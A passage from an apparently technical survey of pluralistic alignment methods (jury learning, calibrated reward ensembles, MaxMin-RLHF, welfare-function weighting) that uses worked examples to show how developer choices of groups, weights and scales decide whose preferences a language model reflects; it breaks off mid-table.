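Gordon and colleagues hold that developers have a "responsibility to make explicit normative decisions about whose voices their classifiers are reflecting", and they do not present jury learning as a neutral way to settle disagreements. They warn that if a developer "selects racist jurors, then the resulting model will be racist", whether or not the selection was deliberate. A developer could also leave out the people most affected by a decision, and the system would model the remaining jurors just as accurately.

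They still think that choosing people is often better than learning from whichever raters were in a large data set and then adjusting the results. The comparison with the pool supports them, because probably nobody had decided that the toxicity classifier should reflect the judgements of a group that was 74% White, and none of the moderators' reasons for their choices would justify it. Jury learning let the moderators change the mix without collecting new ratings. A developer who had to recruit thousands of new raters for every community would probably keep the old ones.

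This argument works only if the person assigning the seats has good judgement and some reason to use it. Gordon and colleagues point out that American courts do not let one person pick a jury, because the parties can argue over its members. They suggest that organisations publish their juries' composition and let the people affected challenge it. They also worry that a platform could blame unpopular decisions on a jury it chose. Jurors in a court also discuss the case before they vote, whereas the model predicts each juror's vote without simulating any discussion.

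*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses similar predictions but leaves the decisions to real moderators. It predicts when a community's moderators are likely to disagree and recommends those cases for a vote by several of them. In simulations with the toxicity data, sending a third of cases to a panel produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller data set that used a real rule from a Reddit community, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to achieve this. The panel members can interpret a new comment for themselves, but they all come from the existing moderation team, so users' views count only to the extent that the moderators share them.

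### Juries for language models

A toxicity jury scores one comment at a time, but a language model could write many different answers to the same request. Sorensen and colleagues describe a more general jury that can handle this. It measures how much each juror likes an answer, then combines the results into a single number using a formula called a welfare function. The developer has to choose both the jurors and the formula. Sorensen and colleagues note that a majority-based formula may let the majority override everyone else, while one that adds up satisfaction may give fanatics too much influence.

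*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) turns the jury into a voting system. A language model writes several candidate answers. Each juror is one rater's personal mixture of the shared reward functions, and it ranks the answers. A voting rule then selects the answer the user sees. When public values change, the developer asks new people to judge some of the original comparisons and fits a personal mixture for each person. The shared functions stay the same, so the update takes few resources.

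The experiment used simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each rater weighted six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The system estimated these weights from 20 comparisons per rater, and the resulting models put 86% to 91% of pairs of answers in the right order. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions, and the experiment repeated every vote with 200 random juries.

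One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The table shows which answers won most often under four voting rules. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.

| Jury | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, because God set men over women | The same |
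| 20th century | Extend the vote, in orderly steps, to women who served in the war | The same |
| 21st century | Yes, the same rights without conditions | The same |
| Ten jurors from each | No, because God set men over women | Extend the vote, in orderly steps, to women who served in the war |

All the juries chose from the same ten answers. The winner depended on which century the jurors came from and, for the mixed jury, also on the voting rule. Across the three questions, all four rules produced the same winner in seven of the nine votes by single-century juries, but in only one of the three votes by mixed juries.

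Equal numbers of seats did not guarantee equal influence. The 16th-century jurors ranked the answers very similarly, while the 20th-century jurors hardly agreed with one another. That probably explains why the 16th-century answer won when first choices mattered most, since ten people who favour the same answer can beat twenty who divide their votes among several.

The results are weak evidence of what people in those centuries believed. Under every voting rule, the 20th-century jury most often chose an answer saying that the state should punish witchcraft. The weights behind this choice were set by hand. Half the cohort are "traditionalists", and the typical one scores that answer 4.8 and a leading answer against witch trials −0.1. The typical "liberal" in the other half scores them 1.4 and 3.4. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that the winners for single-century juries largely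 follow from how the raters were constructed. It also warns that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule could make unrepresentative results look democratically legitimate.

To keep a jury up to date, the developer can recruit new people at regular intervals and retire the oldest jurors. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proves a limit on how far such a jury can be from the current population. The distance is at most the sum of three terms: the error in estimating jurors' values, the error from sampling a limited number of people, and a term for outdated opinions. If the jury covers the latest ω periods and values shift by at most δ per period, the last term is

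(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With jurors from five periods, that comes to 2δ, because the average juror joined two periods ago. A longer window allows a larger jury, which reduces sampling error, but the jurors' opinions are older.

The theorem's target is the current population's values, so the jury would follow a society becoming less tolerant as closely as one becoming more tolerant. A developer who wanted to resist growing intolerance would have to make that choice separately. The shared reward functions also restrict what new jurors can express. If the original functions cover frankness and tact but not privacy, someone who cares mainly about privacy can join the jury, but their model can vote only on the basis of frankness and tact.

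## Where do the weights come from when several reward functions are learned?

A developer who uses a jury has to choose its makeup. When several reward functions are learned, an algorithm can instead find groups of raters with similar preferences and estimate each group's size, but these estimates depend on who is in the rater pool. If one group makes up 40% of the pool, its estimated weight will be about 40%, whatever its share of the users. Other methods require the developer to supply the weights.

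### Sorting raters by their choices

Expectation-maximization is a standard statistical method for data that mix several hidden groups. Chakraborty and colleagues use it to fit one reward model per group when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. The data must show which rater made each choice, and the developer must fix the number of groups in advance. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the results settle:

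1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it.

Suppose a rater chose A over B, A over C and B over C. The first reward model gives these choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.252. The second gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.048. The first product is larger, so the rater joins the first group. Refitting the first model to many such raters raises its probabilities for these choices, so the next round separates the groups more sharply.

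Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, with 30 in each of two groups. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every rater in the right group. The test was easy because the raters formed two groups and the algorithm was set to find two.

This version never estimates a group's weight separately. A group's share is simply the number of raters assigned to it, divided by the total. Softer versions give each rater h a probability q(h, u) of belonging to group u, and choose the weights w(u) that maximise

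sum over raters h and groups u of q(h, u) × log w(u)

subject to the weights adding up to 1. With n raters, the solution is

w(u) = (1/n) × sum over raters h of q(h, u)

Each group's weight is an average over the pool of raters. If the algorithm identifies everyone's group correctly, the weight equals the group's share of the pool. Collecting more choices from the same raters won't bring it closer to the group's share of the population.

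Clustering does correct one distortion, because it counts each rater once. In the earlier example, each minority rater completed more comparisons than each majority rater, which cut the majority's weight in a pooled model from 70% to 40%. Weighting each cluster by its number of raters restores it to 70%.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis adapt the method to DPO, with an algorithm that discovers hidden types of rater and trains a language model for each. An and Du compare this to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. They add that choices between two responses may not contain enough information to separate the types, so raters may need to judge three at a time. Shirali and colleagues also warn that expectation-maximization has no guarantees here, and that identifying the types requires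 further assumptions.

### Matching the split on every pair

*Pairwise calibration* does without rater identities and groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes fitting a small set of reward functions, called an ensemble, to the share of raters who chose each response. Function j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. For two responses y and z, the ensemble's vote for y is

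v(y, z) = sum of α_j over the functions j that score y above z

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this vote equals the share of raters who prefer y to z. Real ensembles only approximate this, and the calibration error is the average squared difference between the vote and the share.

In the example of A, B and C with a 70% majority, an ensemble of two reward functions is enough to match the raters' 70–30 split on every pair. One function ranks A above B above C and has a weight of 0.7, and the other ranks them in reverse and has a weight of 0.3.

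Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard in general, even for a single request, so the fitting procedure adds one function at a time:

1. Train a first reward function on the raters' shares, such as 70%, instead of on a single winning label.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's vote from the raters' share to find the remaining error.
3. Train a new reward function on these errors, leaving the earlier functions unchanged.
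4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to make the squared error as small as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the error on separate data stops falling or the ensemble reaches a chosen size.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, and the first function scores A higher. On its own, it gives A the whole vote, so the remaining error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second function towards B. If the second function then scores B higher, and the two functions have weights α and 1 − α, the squared error on this pair is (0.7 − α)², which is smallest when α = 0.7. This weight comes directly from the raters' split, without anyone entering it by hand. If recruiters had hired a pool in which 40% of raters preferred A, the same procedure would have given the first function a weight of 0.4.

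The experiments fitted eight reward functions to each of four data sets and compared ensembles of them with the best possible single function that gives its whole vote to one response in each pair. When 70% of raters prefer A, such a single function has a squared error of at least 0.09. On all four data sets, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error on new requests than any such single function could. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

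An ordinary reward model can also do well on that benchmark, because it predicts probabilities too. In the A, B, C example, the average squared error of the Bradley-Terry fit's predictions is less than 0.004. The ensemble's real advantage comes in policy training, because each of its functions can train a separate policy. Training a policy on a single reward function lets the top response crowd out the others.

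The raters' shares were also rough estimates, because three of the four data sets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 people per pair. With four raters and a true split of 70–30, sampling alone adds an average squared error of about 0.05, even for a perfect ensemble. In the fourth data set, PersonalLLM, the ensemble matched ten judgements per pair that came from model-based scores rather than from people.

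A calibrated ensemble may not contain the real groups. The same 70–30 split on every pair would arise if 40% of raters ranked A above B above C, 30% ranked A above C above B, and 30% ranked B above C above A. In that pool, 30% like B best and nobody likes C best, whereas in the original pool, 30% like C best and nobody likes B best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that pairwise win rates can't distinguish two such pools, so no algorithm can use them to recover the share of people who like each response best.

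Once the weights are estimated, the developer must still decide how to use them. If the developer picks one of the policies at random for each request, in proportion to its weight, roughly 70% of answers are A and 30% are C, the favourite of the minority with weight 0.3. If the developer instead averages the reward functions with the same weights and chooses the top response, every answer is A.

### Weights that a developer sets

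Some methods leave the weights for the developer to fill in. In multi-objective training, engineers fit K reward models and train a policy to maximise

λ_1 × r_1 + λ_2 × r_2 + … + λ_K × r_K

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer chooses the weights λ, which add up to 1. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid a further round of reinforcement learning by training one policy for each reward and combining the policies. The probability of a response y is then proportional to

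π_1(y)^λ_1 × π_2(y)^λ_2 × … × π_K(y)^λ_K

The developer can fix these weights in advance or have an algorithm choose them under the max-min rule. In one experiment with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, a baseline method gave each a weight of one-third. This makes humour count as much as avoiding harm, even though equal weights look impartial.

Multiplying policies also gives different results from choosing among them at random, even when each group has equal weight. Suppose the majority's policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and the minority's gives them 1%, 19% and 80%. Picking either policy half the time produces B, the compromise, in 19% of answers. Multiplying them with equal weights produces B in about 52%, because a response does badly if either policy gives it a very low probability.

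The scale of the scores matters as much as the weights. In the A, B, C example, A wins with an average of 0.70 when the weights are 70% and 30%. If the minority's scores ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, B would win with an average of 0.72 at the same weights. Fitted scores can differ in scale like this because they depend on how consistently raters choose. If 73% of a group prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model scores the two responses one point apart, but if 95% do, the gap is about three points. A more united group therefore has more influence at the same weight.

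Wang and colleagues rescale the rewards before combining them so that no single reward dominates. They note that other methods subtract each reward's lowest value or divide by its standard deviation. These adjustments can favour different responses, so choosing an adjustment is part of setting the weights.

### Three weightings of the same two groups

Suppose these problems are solved, and the scores for A, B and C are exactly right and on a common scale. As before, the majority's scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 0.5 and 1. A developer could weight the groups equally, in proportion to their shares of the population, or in inverse proportion to those shares, so that the smaller group has the larger weight.

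| Weighting | Majority | Minority | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 70% | 30% | **0.70** | 0.57 | 0.30 | A |
| Equal groups | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.50 | B |
| Inverse shares | 30% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.53 | **0.70** | C |

Each response wins under one weighting scheme. B wins only while the majority's weight is between about 45% and 56%. Equal weighting makes each member of the minority count 2.3 times as much as each member of the majority, and inverse weighting makes them count 5.4 times as much. Someone might defend the extra weight as protecting the minority from being outvoted on everything, but more accurate scores could not show whether that protection is justified.

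Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, compare the same three schemes on a different task, predicting how a country's people answer survey questions. They divide each country into groups by age, gender and other attributes relevant to the question, such as religion. A language model writes several viewpoints for each group and predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer. The method averages the predictions within each group and then combines the group averages.

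They tested it on 28,763 combinations of country and question, using four language models. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Equal weighting did best for every model, with distances of 0.267 to 0.287, while population weighting gave 0.275 to 0.288. The differences between weightings are small compared with the gain over telling the model which country to represent, which gave 0.322 to 0.418.

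Equal weighting won even though the target was the population's own distribution of answers, which population weighting would have matched perfectly if the group predictions and shares had been exact. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for groups with larger weights, so population weighting gave worse predictions more influence. Their shares were also approximate, because they multiplied separate national figures for age, religion and so on as if these were unrelated. They caution that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. The experiment measured accuracy, so its result is not a reason to prefer B to A.

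Inverse weighting did almost exactly as well as equal weighting, probably because it made each group's weight proportional to 1 minus its share. For two groups, this swaps the shares, as in the table above. For groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, it gives weights of 20%, 35% and 45%, whereas weights proportional to 1 divided by the share would give the smallest group 67%. The study had an average of about 32 groups per question. With 32 groups, equal weighting gives each one 3.1%, and this form of inverse weighting can't give any group more than 3.2%. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when small groups have much more weight.

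### Is matching the population neutral?

Population shares are appealing because everyone counts once and nobody has to decide which group deserves more. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank responses the same way for every set of scores consistent with the raters' choices, so the max-min rule does not. For example, adding ten points to every score in one group would change neither its raters' choices nor the way a weighted sum ranks the responses.

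However, the proof does not determine the weights, so the case for equal weights still depends on Shirali and colleagues' moral argument against counting people unequally. They also call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Counting everyone once also requires deciding who "everyone" is. Suppose the majority group makes up 70% of a country but only 40% of a chatbot's users there. Weighting groups by their share of the country's population selects A, but weighting them by their share of users selects C, which averages 0.60 against 0.54 for B and 0.40 for A. A developer could also weight groups by their share of the people the answers affect, many of whom may never use the chatbot.

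Matching people's choices also ignores how strongly they feel. In the earlier variation where nearly everyone thought B was excellent, people still made the same choices between pairs. If the developer picked a policy at random for each answer, a calibrated ensemble of the two groups' reward functions would still produce A in 70% of answers and C in 30%. Average satisfaction would be 0.58, compared with 0.935 if every answer were B.

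More seriously, proportional matching can reproduce prejudice. Suppose a landlord asks whether to turn down an applicant with a foreign-sounding name, and 30% of raters prefer the answer that says yes. A calibrated ensemble must give 30% of its weight to reward functions that favour that answer. If the developer picks policies at random, up to three landlords in ten could receive discriminatory advice. An ordinary reward model would almost always follow the other 70%, so here the pluralistic method does more harm because it represents the minority faithfully.

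*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that calibration may be the wrong goal for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. Someone then has to decide which issues those are. The paper also proves that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the raters unusually often and still keep some of the calibration. But this test measures distance from prevailing opinion. If 70% of raters shared the landlord's prejudice, a tolerant reward function would disagree with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time on that question, compared with 30% for a prejudiced one. The guarantee is also loose, because outliers could still hold up to half the weight when the cutoff is roughly three times the lowest achievable rate of disagreement.

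Proportional matching helps the minority and prevents sudden reversals. In the original example, picking policies in a 70–30 ratio raises the minority's average satisfaction to 0.3, from 0 when the system always answers A, and lowers the majority's from 1 to 0.7. To illustrate reversals, Kim and colleagues consider two responses with almost equal support. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF always gives the slightly more popular one, so a response that moves from 49% to 51% support goes from never being given to always being given. The same shift would barely change a proportional policy.

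Kim and colleagues try to approximate proportionality without knowing the true shares. Anyone who likes a response best will choose it in every pairing, so the response's lowest win rate is an upper limit on the share of people who like it best. In the 70–30 example, the limits are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, gives A 54% of the answers and B and C 23% each. A and C each get about 77% of their proportional share. B gets 23% although nobody likes it best, because the same comparisons could have come from the other pool, in which 30% do.

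In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but some films that people liked best had no chance of being recommended. The proportional method's recommendation did so in only 60% of comparisons, but even the worst-treated film had, on average, a chance of recommendation equal to 49% of the share of people who liked it best. The proportional method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up 30% of raters can never raise its favourite above 65% of answers.

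Xiao and colleagues base their case for majority labels on a guarantee that a response which beats every other by majority vote ranks first. Proportionality conflicts with this guarantee. Kim and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the policy must give that response every time. This leaves no answers for anyone else's favourite, so no rule can meet the requirement and also guarantee each group a share. Their method has a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice, and the developer chooses its value.

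## Does protecting the worst-off group avoid choosing weights?

The max-min rule, which puts the least satisfied group first, weights groups implicitly. The developer doesn't set any weights, but a max-min policy also maximises a weighted average of the groups' scores, with weights that follow from those scores. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores can change the weights, and no one can tell from raters' choices between responses whether that number should be added.

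Chakraborty and colleagues brought the rule into language-model training in 2024 with a method called MaxMin-RLHF. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes it as the standard framework for treating groups of raters fairly.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The case for the method starts with the lower bound, mentioned earlier, on how far a pooled reward model lies from a group's own. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons, the distance between the two models' parameters is at least

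ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that describe a response, and ε measures how much the group's choices differ from other groups' choices. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the bound for a group with 10% of the comparisons is nine times the bound for the group with 90%. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a minimum loss for a group when the policy trains on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. That minimum grows as the group's share shrinks.

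Fitting a separate reward model to each group closes this gap, but the developer still needs a single policy. Chakraborty and colleagues borrow the egalitarian rule from Amartya Sen's work on social choice. If R_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the answers of policy π, they choose π to maximise

(lowest R_u(π) of any group u) − drift(π) / β

The last term is the usual drift penalty. It is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group is worst off.

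After fitting the reward models, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Score the current policy's answers with each group's reward model and find the group with the lowest average.
2. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the drift penalty.

In the earlier example, the majority scores A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the minority scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the policy gives B in 95% of answers and C in 5%. The majority averages 0.57 and the minority 0.525, so the next update favours the minority and makes C more common. Once C exceeds one answer in eleven, the majority becomes the worst-off group and the next update favours it instead.

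Sen's rule concerns individuals, but this objective averages over a group's members and over all requests. Suppose the minority scores 0.9 on 95% of requests and 0 on the other 5%, which are about its religion. Its average is 0.855, so if the majority scores 0.8 on everything, the algorithm treats the majority as worst off. If the algorithm instead found the worst-off group separately for each topic, it would help the minority on religious questions. The developer's choice of what to average over therefore affects who gets protection.

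### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, using the film-review task described earlier, with 80% of the preference data from the majority. Pooled training had not satisfied the minority's preference for short reviews, but max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

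A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters with conflicting preferences. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 67% to 72%.

The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, using each group's preferences. The table shows how often the trained model won when judged by the preferences of the group that became the minority in the skewed data.

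| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Pooled reward, groups 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, groups 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The other group in each pair did about as well under max-min as under pooled training, with win rates of 54.5% to 57.8%. But the simulated raters behind the max-min rewards came in equal numbers from the two groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, sampling error in a single win rate is about 7 points, so these results are only weak evidence for the method. They also don't show how well it protects a group that supplied few comparisons.

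Mukherjee and colleagues tested that by repeating the film-review experiment with different minority shares. As the share fell, the max-min policy served the minority less well, even though the researchers knew which group each rater belonged to. The policy served the two groups almost equally well only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data, its share in the original experiment.

Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on the model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons and the majority supplies the rest, the minority's bound is about 4.4 times the majority's, other things being equal. A developer who tries to protect the worst-off group may therefore be relying on a poor estimate of what that group wants.

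Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a few features of responses from everyone's comparisons, then fitting a separate mixture of those features for each group. A small group's data only has to determine a few mixture weights, not a whole reward model. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The method should work best when the groups share many tastes. If the minority cares about something that hardly affects the majority's choices, the shared features may miss it.

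### The weights inside the rule

The weights appear when the objective is written in another way. A weighted average of the groups' scores is never lower than the lowest score, and it equals the lowest score when the worst-off group has all the weight. Therefore

lowest R_u(π) = minimum over weights λ of the sum of λ_u × R_u(π)

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The problem now resembles a game. The developer picks a policy to make the weighted average high, and an imaginary opponent picks weights to make it low. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the result is the same whichever of them moves first:

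max over π of min over λ of Σ λ_u R_u(π) = min over λ of max over π of Σ λ_u R_u(π)

The opponent's best choice of weights is called the least favourable weights. The max-min policy maximises the weighted average under them, with or without the drift penalty.

In the example without the penalty, if the majority's weight is w, the weighted scores are w for A, 0.5 + 0.1w for B and 1 − w for C. The opponent minimizes the highest score by setting w to 5/11, which gives the minority a weight of 6/11. B and C then both score 6/11, and A scores 5/11.

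Because B and C tie, any mixture of them maximises the weighted average, but only one mixture satisfies both groups equally. If the policy gives B with probability p, the majority averages 0.6p and the minority 1 − 0.5p. These are equal when p is 10/11, so the max-min policy gives B in 10 answers out of 11 and C in the other. Both groups then average about 0.55.

With the penalty, the weights determine the policy completely. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 5, the weights are about 49% for the majority and 51% for the minority. The policy then gives A in 29% of answers, B in 39% and C in 32%.

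Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, also rewrite the objective with weights. They say that all the weight falls on one group, and suggest identifying that group in advance and training for it alone, though they leave this to future work. This is false in the example, where both groups have weight with or without the penalty. With β at 5, their test would select the minority, and training for the minority alone would produce C in 92% of answers and reduce the majority's average to 0.05. All the weight falls on one group only if that group would still be worst off under the policy that suits it best.

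The implied weights come from how much each group gains or loses when the policy changes, not from the size of the groups. Moving from B to C lowers the majority's score by 0.6 and raises the minority's by 0.5, and these changes cancel out when the majority has a weight of 5/11 and the minority 6/11. A developer who adopts the rule chooses a procedure that generates the weights from the scores, rather than choosing the weights directly. This is a version of the relocation claim, and it makes the accuracy and meaning of the scores more important.

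### Where each group's scale starts

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so raters' choices cannot determine where zero lies on a group's scale. But the max-min objective compares one group's raw scores with another's.

Adding 0.7 to every minority score gives 0.7 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.7 for C. The reward model predicts the same choices as before, but the minority now appears better off. The max-min policy becomes A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and the implied weights change to 5/9 for the majority and 4/9 for the minority. C, the minority's favourite, disappears. Other constants can produce almost any result:

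| Added to every minority score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An average with fixed weights doesn't have this problem.

If a developer sets zero at each group's least favourite response, as the original example does, the result depends on which bad responses are in the data. Suppose a language model also writes a response D, which the majority would score −1 and the minority 0. To raise the majority's lowest score to zero, the developer adds 1 to all the majority's scores. The majority now looks better off, so the max-min policy always gives C. Nobody ever receives D, but including it in the data lowers the majority's average score from 0.55 to 0 on the original scale.

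Measuring each group's gain over the starting model also removes arbitrary constants. Huang and colleagues do this for safety scores, requiring the trained model to beat the starting model by a set margin. But if the starting model already favours one group, equal gains preserve that group's advantage. Suppose the starting model gives A in 80% of answers and B and C in 10% each, so the majority averages 0.86 and the minority 0.15. Maximising the smaller gain produces a policy that gives A in 68% of answers and B in 32%. Both groups gain about 0.01, which leaves the minority at 0.16, compared with 0.55 in the original example.

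Max-min also depends on the scale of each group's scores. Larger scores give a group more influence in a weighted average but can give it less under max-min. If zero is set at each group's least favourite response, doubling the minority's scores makes the minority look better off and reduces its influence, so the policy becomes 29% A and 71% B. A more united group has fitted scores that are further apart, so it could lose influence under max-min.

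### Between the average and the worst-off

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and max-min. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula that covers both and everything in between. If person or group i has satisfaction S_i and weight w_i, it maximises

sum of w_i × (S_i)^ρ / ρ

with log S_i in place of (S_i)^ρ / ρ when ρ is 0. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ give more importance to people whose satisfaction is low, and as ρ becomes very negative the result approaches max-min.

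The table applies the formula to the original A, B, C scores, with three sets of weights for the majority and minority.

| ρ | Weights 70–30 | Weights 50–50 | Weights 30–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 100% | B 100% | C 100% |
| 0 | A 25%, B 75% | B 100% | B 60%, C 40% |
| −5 | B 99%, C 1% | B 92%, C 8% | B 85%, C 15% |
| −20 | B 93%, C 7% | B 91%, C 9% | B 89%, C 11% |
| Max-min | B 91%, C 9% | B 91%, C 9% | B 91%, C 9% |

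At ρ = 1 the weights determine the outcome entirely, but at ρ = −20 they change B's share by only four percentage points. A developer can therefore make the weights unimportant by lowering ρ, but must defend the chosen value of ρ instead.

Ding and colleagues prove that explicit weights can stop mattering altogether before ρ reaches the max-min limit. Their study concerns how to spend a limited budget for human labels when an AI model labels the remaining comparisons. Each person's "satisfaction" is the accuracy of the labels that represent their preferences. Suppose one allocation of the budget is uniquely best for the worst-served person and gives that person a score of m. Let m₂ be the worst-served person's score under the next-best allocation. The weights have no effect once

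ρ < −log(1 / smallest weight) / log((m + c) / (m₂ + c))

where c is a constant that the researchers add to every score. This threshold can be extreme. If m is 0.80, m₂ is 0.79, the smallest weight is 1/80 and c is 0.5, the value in their experiments, then ρ must be below about −570.

Their experiments lowered ρ only as far as −5. They used simulated people and doubled the weight of a random tenth of them. At ρ = 1, this raised the accuracy of that group's labels by 9 to 10 points. With double weight at ρ = −5, the group was still about 4 points ahead of its result with equal weights at ρ = 1. Lowering ρ to −5 without changing the weights improved the worst-served tenth by at most 0.3 points. Explicit weights therefore still had a clear effect at a ρ that the researchers chose to limit inequality.

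Ding and colleagues also show that if the budget is large enough to give every group some minimum level of accuracy, there is a set of positive weights for which an allocation that meets all the minimums also maximises the ordinary weighted average. A developer who sets minimum standards can therefore arrive at the same allocation as one who sets weights.

Label accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and means the same thing for every group, so comparing it across groups shows which is worst off. Reward models' scores for a chatbot's answers have no common scale, so they don't allow the same direct comparison.

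### What raters' choices can support

Egalitarian rules need more information from each rater than the usual data may contain. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, everyone scores one response 2, while half the raters score another response 3 and the rest score it 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian rule ranks the first response higher. If each rater compares the two responses once, the votes split evenly, as they would if nobody cared which response they got.

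Halpern and colleagues report proofs that one comparison per rater cannot reveal which of two responses an egalitarian rule should favour. The proofs cover models in which a rater's score is a weighted sum of a response's features. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover how tastes vary across the population, because they show which preferences occur together in the same person. In a related model, also under structural conditions, having each rater choose the best of three responses gives almost complete information.

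Even complete knowledge of raters' tastes doesn't determine where zero falls on each rater's scale. In the example, half of the raters score the responses 2 and 3. Subtracting 2 from both scores makes them 0 and 1, while the other half's scores stay at 2 and 1. Every rater is as likely to make each choice as before, but max-min now prefers the divisive response, because its lowest score is 1 and the other's is 0. The models in the proofs avoid this ambiguity by giving a score of zero to any response whose features are all zero. Which responses those are depends on how engineers describe responses in numbers, which raters don't control.

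### The case for the worst-off

Giving priority to the worst-off is a principled moral position that a developer can defend without claiming to be neutral. People who didn't know which group they would belong to might well choose it to avoid the worst outcome. In the example, a system that always answers A gives the majority 1 and the minority 0. The max-min policy gives both groups 0.55, so being outnumbered no longer makes the minority lose on every request.

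The max-min rule also removes an arbitrary influence on ordinary reward models, which is how many comparisons each group supplies. When recruiters drew 40% of raters from the majority group instead of 70%, the Borda winner changed from A to C. The max-min policy would stay the same, even if one group also completed more of the tasks, provided that both groups supplied enough comparisons to train accurate reward models. Someone who objects to letting recruitment or workloads decide whose views prevail has a good reason to prefer the max-min rule.

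But because the rule ignores group size, it would lower the majority's average from 1 to 0.55 to raise the minority's from 0 to 0.55 even if the minority were only 1% of the population. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may accept that, but someone persuaded by the economist John Harsanyi's theorem in favour of weighted averages would not. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, since splitting one group can reveal a new worst-off group inside it.

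A group that is hard to please can also dominate the policy. Suppose a third group scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.1. The max-min policy becomes 9% A and 91% C, which raises the third group's average from about 0.01 to 0.09 and lowers the majority's from 0.55 to 0.09. If the system is failing the third group, there is a moral argument for that sacrifice. But the group's scores may be low only because of where its reward model put zero, and raters' comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases.

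## Who decides what counts as a group?

Someone has to define the groups before group weights or the max-min rule can be applied, and regrouping people can change the result as much as changing a weight. In the running example, the minority makes up 30% of the population and scores A, B and C at 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the 0.5 is an average, with half the minority scoring B at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, while both halves score A at 0 and C at 1.

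If the developer treats the minority as one group, the max-min policy gives B in 10 of 11 answers and C in the other. If the developer treats its two halves as separate groups, the policy gives A half the time and C half the time, and never gives B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Under the first policy, the half that dislikes B averages only 0.18, but this doesn't show in the group average because the other half averages 0.91. Under the second policy, all three groups average 0.5.

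When groups have equal weight, splitting one can change the result even if its two halves agree. Splitting the minority raises its combined weight from a half to two-thirds, so C wins, while splitting the majority instead would make A win.

| Rule | Minority as one group | Minority split into halves |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | A | A |
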